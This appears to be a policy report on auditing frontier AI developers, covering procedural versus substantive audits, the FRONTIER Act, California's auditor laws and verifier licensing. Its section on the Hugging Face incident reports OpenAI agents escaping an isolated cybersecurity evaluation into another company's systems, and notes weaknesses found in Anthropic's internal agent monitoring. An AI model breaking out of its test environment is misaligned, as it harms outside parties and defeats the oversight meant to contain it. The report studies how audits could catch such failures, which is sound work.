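An auditor needs a settled criterion to give a pass or a fail, but can find faults without one. The US and UK government institutes test models even though there is no agreed limit on risk, and developers have fixed problems the institutes found. METR likewise did not have to settle how much risk is acceptable before showing that part of Anthropic's reasoning was inadequate.

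A defender of the procedural-first view can reply that these were useful findings but not audits. A tester who reports that a filter misses one dangerous request in ten has not said whether that is too many, and the developer can release the model anyway. The defender is right that such a finding is not a verdict, but an official who knew the failure rate would be better informed than one who knew only that the company had switched on the filter by the promised date.

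Officials have also made substantive decisions without published standards. According to ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the Trump administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) claims that the administration was regularly preventing releases on "unspecified criteria". ARI wants binding federal standards, so it has an interest in making the existing arrangement look arbitrary. If its account is roughly right, however, officials judged models without settled standards, which left outsiders unable to check their judgements.

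Definitions can also take years to settle. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on OpenAI's proposal of the same name, Khan (2026) gives the example of a US law on reporting cyberattacks. Congress passed it in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

### How much of a framework can an auditor use?

The frameworks are less ready for auditing than supporters of doing procedural audits first imply. Many of the promises in them contain no number, date or named action, so an auditor has to decide what they require. Deciding this takes the kind of substantive judgement that procedural audits were supposed to postpone.

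Developers can also change a promise that becomes inconvenient. ARI contends that over the past two years all three leading developers have retreated from safety promises or found ways around them. OpenAI disputes the best-known accusation, over GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic gave reasons for its changes, but each company decided for itself what its promise required.

The best reply is that audits would improve the frameworks. Suppose Larkfield's framework grows to 40 promises, and the first auditor finds that only 22 are specific enough to check. If the report is public, customers and officials can ask about the other 18. If the second auditor can check 30, the audits have improved the criterion they started with. If the number stays at 22, Larkfield has learned that it can keep its promises vague without consequences, and more procedural audits are unlikely to help.

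A compliance audit can also leave a company's disclosures largely unchecked. Khan points out that under OpenAI's proposal a developer would write the framework, write the report on each model and choose what to redact. The yearly auditor would not check whether the reports were complete or the redactions justified. That is a serious gap if lawmakers expect to use the disclosures to decide what standards to write. The Illinois act closes part of the gap by having the auditor check for misleading statements.

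### What compliance auditors would learn

A year of compliance auditing would teach outsiders where a developer keeps its system logs, who can override a safeguard and which staff know about past failures. The developer would learn how to give outsiders access without exposing its secrets. A substantive auditor could use the same contracts, secure reading rooms and staff contacts the next year.

The auditors' skills would transfer less well. An accountant who has spent a year comparing Larkfield's test dates with its release dates still can't design a biological test. If Larkfield hired only an accounting firm, the audits could run for five years without training anyone to judge the model. Procedural audits would prepare a team for substantive ones only if it included technical specialists from the beginning, even when most of the early work is checking records.

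Procedural audits are not quite ready to start either. Khan writes that no meaningful pool of people qualified to audit frontier AI exists today, and she applies this to OpenAI's compliance audits as well as to tests of models. Procedural audits are still closer to ready than substantive ones, because an auditor with ordinary training can compare Larkfield's checklist with its system logs. But lawmakers who expect a careful compliance audit of every developer in the first year will probably be disappointed.

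People may also read a clean compliance report as proof of safety. The auditor could write on the first page, "Larkfield followed its framework in 2028. We did not assess whether its models are safe enough." But Larkfield's sales staff could still shorten this to "independently audited". A ban on misleading statements, like the one in Illinois, would give officials some grounds to object, although the claim is literally true.

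The misreading would matter more if a clean report helped a company win business. OpenAI proposes that US federal agencies should not use frontier systems that lack a recognised safety evaluation. Under its proposal, evaluators should assess the system as agencies would use it, with its safeguards, so a compliance report should not be enough. If officials accepted one anyway because nothing better was available, Larkfield could win a government contract with a filter that nobody outside the company had tested.

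### What a delay costs

Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law on 6 July 2026, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), and the audits start nearly 18 months later, in January 2028. Ziosi and her co-authors describe how much changed in just the year after California passed SB 53, when models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. The first Illinois auditors may therefore examine models that can do things the legislators never considered.

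King's argument about outdated standards applies here too. A technical limit that legislators wrote in July 2026 might be useless by January 2028, whereas a requirement that a developer follow its current framework would still apply, partly because the developer can rewrite the framework. The developer might tighten its rules as its models become more dangerous, but it might also loosen them because a competitor is close behind, and the compliance auditor would check whichever version was in force.

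Early standards can also be hard to change. In the United States, as Khan explains, an agency that wants to change a binding rule must normally publish a proposal, take comments and give reasons. These steps protect the public from rules that companies have quietly shaped, but they take time. ARI's plan would deliberately make technical requirements harder to relax, by letting regulators do so only if the public kept at least the same margin of safety. Proving that would require a reliable way to measure the margin, which regulators lack. However, the whole plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

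Procedural rules can also become hard to change. After a few years, developers would have compliance departments, audit firms would have steady business, and officials could point to a system that seemed to work. All would have reasons to resist a more demanding stage. The later stage can also be dropped in negotiations, as New York's audit requirement was after months of talks. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, industry had heavy influence in those talks.

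Whether delay is cheaper than a premature standard depends mostly on what happens when a model does badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5 of the next 100 releases are too dangerous. A crude test flags 60% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 20% of the safe ones. It would flag

5 × 0.6 = 3 dangerous models and 95 × 0.2 = 19 safe ones.

If the law blocked every flagged model, it would stop 19 safe releases to prevent three dangerous ones. Many people would call that premature. If a flag led only to a closer examination, there would be 22 examinations. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the simplest level of audit costs $300,000–600,000, so all 22 would cost $6.6–13.2 million, which is very little for companies of this size.

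The crude test would also miss two of the five dangerous models, and a company might advertise a passing result as proof that its model is safe. Still, the example shows that the fourth premise conflates running a test with using it to ban models. Immature tests are a good reason to delay automatic bans, but a crude test's first results can be useful long before anyone would trust it to block a release.

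### The FRONTIER Act's start dates

The FRONTIER Act would start compliance audits by a fixed date, but adequacy assessments would wait for the government to license a suitable assessor, which might never happen. Under the text the U.S. House received in July 2026, a large frontier developer would have to hire a compliance auditor within a year of enactment. A company that grew large enough later would have 90 days. Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) for an adequacy assessment, within a year of the government first licensing an IVO that had room for a client.

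Both columns of the table show scenarios in which the bill becomes law, as introduced, on 1 July 2027. In one, the government licenses the first IVO quickly, and in the other it takes three years longer.

| Event | Quick licensing | Slow licensing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on new state audit duties begins | 1 July 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| Government's licensing rules are due | 28 December 2027 | 28 December 2027 |
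| First IVO with room for a client gets a licence | 1 March 2028 | 1 March 2031 |
| Large developers must have compliance auditors | 1 July 2028 | 1 July 2028 |
| Very large developers must have IVOs | 1 March 2029 | 1 March 2032 |
| First adequacy reports are due | About 1 September 2029 | About 1 September 2032 |

In the slow case, the largest developers could operate for more than four and a half years after enactment without an adequacy assessment. The bill sets a deadline for the licensing rules but no deadline for issuing the first licence, and it does not require the government to carry out the assessments itself in the meantime.

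Licensing could be slow even if everyone acts in good faith. Before issuing a licence, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must find that every part of an applicant's plan, including its tests and methods, is adequate to ensure that the models the applicant assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. If no applicant has tests that good, the Under Secretary must refuse them all, and the shortage of reliable tests that justified waiting would then prolong the wait.

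The bill has two partial remedies. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, would report every year on how many IVOs had licences, how many clients they could take and what was keeping others out. Congress would then know about the delay, but would have to pass another law to fix it. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with or without an IVO. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days at a time. But without IVOs, the Secretary would have to learn of the danger from incident reports, the developers' own summaries or government testers.

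A slow start would do more harm under the ban on new state duties. In ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the group's president, Brad Carson, objects that the private market for assessments "will take years to set up" while the bill would override state laws immediately. Khan had warned of the same gap in OpenAI's proposal. Trahan's revised outline, which would keep more protective state laws, would partly address the objection.

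Licensing the first IVO quickly could cause a different problem. The licence would apparently start a one-year deadline for every very large developer, even if the IVO were small and had room for only one client. If there were five such developers, the other four would have to find an assessor that might not exist yet, and officials would be under pressure to license weaker ones.

A licensing deadline would help if lawmakers also decided what happens if officials miss it. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that California's legislature passed a bill requiring the state to certify verification organisations by January 2028. For the federal bill, the obvious fallback would be to have a government team assess the largest developers until private assessors are ready.

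### Other ways to order the work

ARI would start both kinds of audit at once and have the government do them. In its August blueprint, ARI argues that each finds failures the other misses. Tests can reveal that a model has crossed a threshold and the company has done nothing about it, while an inspection of the company can reveal that it never ran the tests. Federal testers would work alongside a permanent oversight team, like the staff the Federal Reserve assigns to the largest banks. ARI would limit the audits to developers that have trained, or started training, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

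In ARI's plan, private firms could later share the work of checking compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. ARI thinks officials can maintain the necessary expertise but probably can't keep up with the volume of work as developers and models increase in number. This seems a bit optimistic about expertise, because the people who can test frontier models can earn far more at the companies that build them.

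Brundage and colleagues would also begin both kinds of audit together, but with private auditors. Their plan starts with shallow audits and makes them deeper, rather than checking developers' promises before checking safety.

Another option is to require substantive audits only for the largest developers, as the FRONTIER Act does. King defends this as matching effort to risk. But revenue is a poor guide to danger, and King would have the bill cover developers that meet either of its two size tests instead of both. That would include laboratories that spend heavily before they sell anything.

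A capability threshold would track danger more directly. OpenAI proposes that CAISI-certified organisations regularly conduct technical assessments of developers above certain thresholds. King suggests that the law should cover any model that scores highly on at least one of several government-approved tests, regardless of how much computing power its developer used.

Tests that are too unreliable to judge safety can still be used to decide who needs an audit, because a mistake matters less there. If a crude test wrongly puts Larkfield's harmless translation model above the threshold, Larkfield pays for an unnecessary audit. A test that missed a dangerous model would do more harm, so lawmakers should set the threshold low and use more than one test.

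OpenAI favours government testing alongside private compliance audits for the most capable models. Government testers have classified information about weapons that a private auditor may not be able to see. Khan adds that private assessors are most useful when there are too many assessments for the government to handle, and there are only about five frontier developers. A government team might therefore start sooner than a new private market and be easier to keep independent.

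OpenAI's proposal would let CAISI recommend changes but not block a release. Khan's main criticism is that if CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead without penalty, which would make the requirement weakest when CAISI was busiest. She suggests a short extension instead. She also thinks that about $100 million a year, the funding in an earlier draft of the federal bill, would buy enough computing power but might not attract enough experts.

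The table shows how each plan applies to the Larkfield model that scored 74 on the company's biological test. Larkfield kept every promise, but its filter misses one determined attacker in ten.

| Plan | Would an outsider test the filter? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural audits first | Not until the next stage begins | The next stage may never begin |
| Both at once, by the government | Yes, from the start | Hiring enough experts |
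| Substantive audits for the largest developers only | Perhaps, if Larkfield is large enough and the IVO runs its own tests | Size is a poor guide to danger |
| Substantive audits above a capability threshold | Yes, if the first test detects the model's ability | A poor test could miss a dangerous model |
| Government tests alongside private compliance audits | Yes, unless the testers run out of time | Larkfield can release the model anyway |

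Government testing alongside compliance audits looks like the best plan for the next few years, because it can start with institutes that already exist and doesn't depend on a private market. It would need a better rule for missed deadlines. The government could also use the capability threshold to decide which models to test first.

### The Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in which the agents were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

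A procedural auditor could plausibly have found weaknesses in the isolation beforehand, but only if OpenAI had made checkable promises about it. If a rule required testers to block external connections, the auditor could have checked the network settings against it. If a rule required staff to respond to alerts within an hour, the auditor could have checked how long they took to answer earlier alerts. If the company had made no such promises, or if staff had followed inadequate ones exactly, the auditor would have had no breach to report.

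A substantive auditor could have asked skilled attackers to try to break out of the test environment. The auditor could also have staged a harmless escape without warning the staff on duty, and measured how long they took to notice and trace it. Even without a numerical limit on risk, it is clear that agents in an isolated test should not reach another company's systems. The incident therefore counts against the claim that substantive audits must wait for settled standards, at least for safeguards with an obvious purpose.

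An ordinary pre-release test of the model would probably have missed both problems, because they were in the company's own testing arrangements. To find them, an auditor would have needed access to internal systems and permission to attack them. A METR employee had that access and permission at Anthropic in March 2026, and found new vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal agents.

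Either audit might not have prevented the incident. An auditor who didn't know it was coming would have had to choose which of many internal systems to examine, and might have chosen the wrong one. In a yearly audit, the auditor might also have approved a test environment that engineers changed a month later.

The incident supports doing some procedural work first. Substantive auditors often test capable models with safeguards lowered, which can be dangerous. Before a test begins, someone should confirm that the model is isolated, the alerts work and a named person can stop the test. Those checks might take days, so they would not justify postponing the tests for a year.

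METR's investigation after the attack also shows how much outsiders can depend on a developer. The Next Web reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of model access, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. That amount is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the cost of an entire audit at their lowest level. A compliance audit would give investigators useful experience with the company's records, but someone would still have to pay for the technical work.

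### When to move to the next stage

A plan that begins with procedural audits needs a way to tell when the next stage should start. OpenAI's condition is that CAISI has enough expertise and capacity, but people could argue for years about whether it does. ARI would have an official certify, separately for each type of risk and using criteria fixed in advance, that there are enough accredited assessors. That is better, although having enough assessors would not show that their tests were any good.

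The conditions below are more specific. Their numbers are only illustrations, but lawmakers should choose their own before the first stage begins, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a particular company.

| Next stage | Conditions an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Outside tests with published results | Testers have signed access agreements; a security team has tried and failed to escape from the test environment; a named person can stop a test |
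| Formal opinions on adequacy | Two separate teams reach the same result on at least nine in ten models near the threshold; reviewers find faults in fewer than 5% of test questions; assessors have enough staff for every covered developer |
| Binding limits on release | The regulator has published a limit and its reasons; officials have tried it on at least ten earlier releases and published the verdicts; developers can appeal |

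The tests could start almost immediately and run alongside the first compliance audits. The condition on agreement covers only models near the threshold because most models are easy to classify and would raise the overall agreement rate. Suppose two teams test the same 20 models. Both call 17 safe and one dangerous, and each calls one more dangerous that the other calls safe. The teams agree on 90% of the models but on only one of the three that either called dangerous, which is a poor basis for blocking a release.

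A backup date is also necessary because developers that dislike substantive audits would gain from every delay. For example, if private assessors were not ready two years after compliance audits began, government testers would start giving opinions on adequacy instead, and would state how uncertain those opinions were.

Some events should bring forward a developer's substantive audit. If Larkfield could no longer rule out that its model had crossed a dangerous threshold, or if one of its models caused a serious incident during internal use, an outside team should examine that model and its safeguards at once, even if other developers were still undergoing only procedural audits.

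## Who should validate the tests and license the auditors?

No existing body has the legal power, technical knowledge and independence to both validate the tests and license the auditors, so several will probably have to share the work. Other industries already license and inspect auditors, and the AI industry can copy much of what they do. Validating tests of dangerous abilities is newer and harder, and it matters mainly for substantive audits.

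### Five tasks

Somebody has to write the standards, validate the tests, license the auditors, inspect their work and remove those who do it badly. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes AI standards, which set out what a system or its developer must do, from audit standards, which set out how to carry out an audit. A procedural audit needs only audit standards, because the developer's framework takes the place of AI standards.

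| Task | Procedural audit of Larkfield | Substantive audit of Larkfield |
|---|---|---|
| Write standards | Decide how many log entries to sample and when a deviation is material | Also decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Validate tests | Unnecessary, since an auditor who reruns Larkfield's test only has to run it as Larkfield promised | Show what a score reveals about the danger |
| License auditors | Check their independence and their skill with records and interviews | Also check their skill in biology, hacking or whatever else they will test |
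| Inspect their work | Have a second auditor reopen a sample of the logs | Have a second team repeat a sample of the tests |
| Remove bad auditors | Act when an auditor misses obvious breaches or hides a conflict of interest | Also act when an auditor keeps using tests that no longer work |

### How to validate a test

Suppose a public body wants to replace Larkfield's biological test with one that every developer can use. It first defines the ability it wants to measure, such as helping someone with basic training find out why a laboratory procedure failed. The definition should also say what doesn't count, such as reciting facts from a textbook. If the body wrote the questions first, it might define the ability as whatever those questions happened to measure.

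Biologists then draft 240 questions about harmless procedures, and two other biologists answer each one without seeing the official answer. If either disagrees with it, a third corrects the question or drops it, which leaves 200. Expert reviewers have missed many flaws in other tests, so the body should also compare how several models do on each question. If weak models get a question right and strong ones get it wrong, the official answer may be wrong.

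People have to take the test too, so that a model's score can be compared with theirs. Suppose 30 novices with internet access average 25 out of 100, and 30 working biologists average 65. A model that scores 60 is close to the experts, at least on these questions. If the novices had averaged 55, the same score would put the model only slightly above them.

Next, the body looks for leaked answers. The developer could search its training data for the questions, but outsiders would have to trust the search. The body could instead write 50 new questions that people find as hard as the old ones. If a model scores 74% on the old questions and 56% on the new ones, some of the old ones were probably in its training data, because chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50.

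Leaked test questions can be a problem even if nobody trains a model on the answers. Manheim and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, where OpenAI secretly had access to Epoch AI's questions and many of the answers. They point out that selection effects can invalidate a benchmark in such a case. For example, a company might try several versions of a model and release the one that happens to do best on the test.

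The body also has to set the rules for elicitation, including the tools, the number of attempts and whether the model has its safety training. Without these rules, Larkfield could choose between the 74 its own testers got and the auditor's 88. The rules should require a minimum effort, and an auditor who gets a higher score with more effort should report that score as well.

Justifying the threshold is probably the most expensive step. The threshold is supposed to mark the point at which the model gives attackers real help, and comparing a model's score with people's scores doesn't show where that point is. To find it, the body would need to run trials in which novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without models of different strengths. Hong and colleagues' trial of 153 people was too small to settle the question. If 10% of novices succeed without a model, a trial needs about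 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 20%. Until someone runs a trial like that, the threshold is largely a matter of judgement, and the body should admit this and publish its reasons.

Some test questions should be public so that outsiders can criticise them, and the rest should be secret. Manheim and colleagues warn that any public knowledge of a test's contents could compromise it when developers retrain their systems on recent public data. But a developer could also record the secret questions whenever an auditor runs them on the developer's computers, so the body needs secure computers of its own or a steady supply of new questions.

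The last step is to set a date for revising or retiring the test. The body might review it every year, or sooner if the best models score above 95 or reviewers find faults in more than 5% of the questions. Advances in other tools can also make a test obsolete. Manheim and colleagues note that a model with no potential for bioterrorism today could gain it as biological design tools improve. After each revision, the body should run a few older models on the new version to check whether a score of 60 still means the same thing.

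### California's two laws

California enacted two laws about AI auditors in September 2026, but neither requires a developer to hire one. SB 813 covers auditors who assess risk, and AB 1405 covers those who check compliance with state law.

Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating its own IVOs. Applicants must show that they are qualified and list the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess risks, employs people with enough technical expertise and is independent of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation, for example after a conflict of interest or a lapse in cybersecurity.

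SB 813 does not require the agency to validate an applicant's benchmarks, but the agency must convene working groups on standards, with members including safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have had a new commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The advanced standard would have included criteria for a system's safety, reliability and foreseeable risks. Legislators dropped both standards, which correspond roughly to procedural and substantive audits.

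The 2028 deadline applies to the rules, and SB 813 sets no date for designating the first IVO, so California could meet the deadline without having one. Developers also have little legal reason to use an IVO. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. If someone sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

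From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a paid check of whether Larkfield had done so would appear to count. A laboratory that measured only what Larkfield's model could do would apparently not have to register. Registration would then be compulsory for procedural auditors, but many of the people who test models could ignore both laws.

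Registration does little to test an auditor's competence. An auditor must supply contact details, any certifications, a description of its services in up to 500 words and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it does not require the agency to check this before issuing a registration number. The agency learns of bad auditors mainly through complaints, which it may investigate. It may remove an auditor from the register after giving the auditor a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

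The rules on independence are more demanding. An auditor may not review its own work or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company in the previous 12 months. People working on an audit may not seek a job with the company until they have finished. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting a job there for 12 months afterwards. Under the final version, someone could finish Larkfield's audit on Friday and apply to Larkfield on Monday. Removing the waiting period seems like a mistake, because hoping for a job may influence an auditor almost as much as negotiating for one.

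Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. The profession's standards on conflicts of interest are well developed, but its standards weren't designed to assess whether an accountant understands AI.

MLex (2026) describes the California laws as a likely preview of what other states will do the following year, since federal legislation had stalled. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia has ordered a study on licensing AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027.

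### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would give the US government much more control over who assesses the largest developers. Under the text that the U.S. House of Representatives received, each applicant for an IVO licence would submit a plan describing its proposed benchmarks and methods, how it would keep them up to date, how it would check that a developer had fixed a problem, and its staff's technical qualifications. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would approve or refuse the application, so officials would judge each applicant's tests instead of writing their own.

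Panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks would advise the Under Secretary on granting and revoking licences. A panel on biological weapons could review the validation steps with an applicant and ask how novices had scored or who had checked the questions. But the bill does not require this review, and it leaves the rules for forming panels to later regulations. If those regulations don't require panels to publish their advice, outsiders will struggle to tell whether anyone examined the tests properly.

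An IVO could lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete, if its plan was misleading, if it lost its independence from the AI industry, or if a model it had verified turned out not to have acceptable risk mitigation. The last ground has a sensible exception for an IVO that found the problem and recommended an adequate fix, if the failure happened because the developer ignored the recommendation. Suppose Larkfield's IVO reports that the biological filter misses one determined attacker in ten, and Larkfield leaves the filter alone. If an attacker then gets through, the IVO should keep its licence, whereas an IVO that had called the filter adequate should lose it.

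The threat of losing a licence is weaker than it looks, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a careless IVO always has four models under its care, each with a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year. The chance that none of them does so in five years is

0.98^20 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

If a careful IVO's models each had a 0.5% chance, the figure would be about 90%. Both IVOs would probably have spotless records after five years, so the government could not tell from those records which one was careless.

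Officials would have to check the IVOs' work to find out sooner. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings, which is the closest thing in the bill to an inspection, but the bill does not require any particular number of these checks. Requiring officials to repeat one assessment in five, chosen at random, would make the threat of a check more credible.

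Lawsuits would add little pressure. The bill protects a licensed IVO from almost all claims over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed. The exception is for death or serious injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which plaintiffs would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is arguably reasonable, since a small non-profit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar disaster. But if nobody can sue over ordinary carelessness, the government has to be more willing to revoke licences.

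The bill would not license compliance auditors. It would require them to have demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. But the developer would choose the auditor, and the bill does not appear to provide for inspecting compliance auditors or barring bad ones. This omission is strange, because licensing and inspection are easier for procedural audits than for substantive ones. For example, an inspector could check Larkfield's system logs to see whether the auditor had missed the late filter.

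### One set of tests or many?

The government could instead require every auditor to use the same benchmarks, which would make results easier to compare. Under the FRONTIER Act, Larkfield's IVO might use written questions while a rival's IVO used laboratory exercises, and a reader could not tell from two favourable reports which model was safer. Larkfield could also read the approved plans first and choose the IVO whose tests it expected to pass.

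A common set would also be cheaper to validate. A laboratory trial with 400 people might be too expensive for one IVO, but a public body could run it once and let every auditor use the result.

The disadvantage of shared tests is that an error or a leak would affect every audit. Developers would also have more reason to design their models around the tests. Manheim and colleagues warn that when regulators set a numerical limit and compliance costs money, companies feel pressure to get as close to the limit as they can without exceeding it. If IVOs use different tests, a model that has learned to pass one may still fail another.

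Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification, praises the FRONTIER Act because it "does not freeze a single testing method into statute". That is a good argument against writing tests into law, but a technical body could instead maintain a common set of tests and replace questions as needed.

The best arrangement is probably for every IVO to run a short common set of tests and add its own. The government could also give each IVO the same three models, whose abilities government testers had already studied closely. If one of the models could reliably help a novice with laboratory work and an IVO found that it couldn't, officials would learn that the IVO's methods were too weak, without waiting for a disaster. An outside body checks medical laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents it already knows. The bill would let the Under Secretary set minimum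 requirements for assessments, and this check could be one of them.

### The dispute over competing verifiers

Supporters of private verification think competition would keep the tests up to date. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law can, so a fixed set of perfect rules won't work. He prefers a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

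The idea resembles the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield, now at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed in 2023. In their model, the government sets an outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Companies choose and pay their regulator. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government revokes the licences of those that don't achieve the outcome. The government then needs less technical knowledge than it would to regulate the companies directly.

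AI policy researcher Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares the proposed verifiers to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate bundles of loans, and if one agency refused a bundle the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The US government had approved the agencies, but a strict agency would have lost customers immediately, while the penalties for lax ratings were about a decade away and never large enough to threaten the firms. Scholl expects AI verifiers to behave the same way, doing the minimum the government requires and competing on speed and cost.

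The comparison is strong because the FRONTIER Act would also let developers choose and pay their verifiers. A developer could therefore switch verifiers after an unwelcome report, as X did under the EU's Digital Services Act. Years could also pass before a catastrophe exposed a lax verifier, as the calculation about licences shows.

AI could be worse in one respect, because customers might not punish a developer for choosing a lenient verifier. Scholl points out that property buyers usually want strict fire rules because their own building might burn down. A company that buys access to an AI model may prefer a lightly checked one with more features, since most of the victims of a catastrophe would be other people.

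Defenders of the bill can reply that its rules are stronger than those the rating agencies faced. The government would see each verifier's methods in advance, receive its reports directly and have power to revoke its licence. These advantages depend on officials having the time and knowledge to use them. Fathom itself wants the government to have more tools for making companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

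Scholl mentions a proposed remedy for the rating agencies, which was to assign them at random. He thinks this would destroy the competition that is supposed to improve verifiers' methods, because a verifier would no longer win clients by being better. An experiment with factory auditors in India suggests a way to avoid this problem.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, involving 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

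Under the new system, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Technical staff later repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system was largely a sham. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then cleaned up, and their pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings are spread, so this was a modest but real improvement.)

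This is much better evidence than the history of the rating agencies, because the researchers ran a randomized experiment and measured the pollution themselves. But the new system changed who chose the auditor, who paid and who checked the work, so the main result doesn't show how much assigning auditors at random achieved on its own.

The bonuses for accuracy partly answer Scholl. A central pool could assign AI verifiers at random at first, then give more work or higher fees to those whose findings held up when another team repeated their work. Verifiers would still compete, but to satisfy the inspectors instead of the developers. The cost would be small. If five developers each needed a $2 million audit every year and inspectors repeated a fifth of the work, the pool would need about $12 million a year, which a levy on the developers could cover.

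AI auditors cannot directly measure the chance of a biological attack, whereas a second pollution inspector can remeasure a chimney's emissions and show that the first reading was wrong. The Gujarat reforms could make AI auditors report their results more honestly, but someone would still have to validate the tests.

There are also far fewer frontier developers than factories. With five developers and perhaps three qualified verifiers, a random draw would often give a developer the same verifier as the year before. The draw would still stop the developer from dismissing a verifier over an unwelcome report.

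### Who gains from the rules?

Many of the organisations that advise lawmakers on AI audits would gain from particular rules. BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems, supported an earlier version of AB 1405, and its chief executive testified for the bill at a committee hearing. A register may well improve the market, but it also makes it harder for new firms to compete with established ones. Accounting firms benefit from the provision that lets them use their own profession's standards. Clark helped to propose the market and works for a developer that would be a customer in it.

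Fathom accepts no donations from corporations, including AI developers. But the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of the bill, so its reputation is at stake if private verification goes badly. Lawmakers need advice from such groups because few other people know the subject. They should be most careful about proposals that require audits without funding anyone to inspect those audits.

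A developer can influence an auditor through access as well as fees. An auditor that relies on free access to a developer's models, as METR did when it investigated the Hugging Face attack, could lose that access after a critical report. A central pool could buy the access instead, or the law could require developers to provide it to any licensed auditor.

### Comparing the candidates

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, comes closest to a complete model. It is a non-profit corporation supervised by the US financial markets regulator. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects audits and can fine or bar auditors. Most of its funding comes from fees that listed companies and brokers must pay by law, so a company can't punish the board by taking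 its business elsewhere. An AI version could do four of the five tasks in the same way, but the PCAOB offers no model for validating tests of dangerous abilities, because financial auditors don't use such tests.

The table compares such a body with the other main candidates.

| Candidate | Legal power | Expertise | Speed | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cannot force developers to give it access | Experience of testing models, and access to government secrets | Already testing | Takes no audit fees, but relies on developers' cooperation and answers to politicians |
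| The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary, with expert panels | Could grant and revoke licences | Unknown, since the office does not exist | Licensing rules due in 180 days, with no deadline for the first licence | The Secretary of Commerce makes the appointment; rules for the panels come later |
| A non-profit modelled on the PCAOB | Strong, if Congress grants it | Would have to recruit | Slow to set up | Good, if a compulsory levy pays for it |
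| An audit standards board | None of its own, but regulators could adopt its standards | Could draw on auditors, developers and outside critics | Could issue guidance quickly once it exists | Depends on who pays and who has a seat |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cannot force developers to give it access | Experience of testing models, and access to government secrets | Already testing | Takes no audit fees, but relies on developers' cooperation |
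| International standards bodies | None of their own, but laws and contracts can adopt their standards | Strong on managing risk, weaker on frontier models | Slow | Mixed, since companies help to write the standards |
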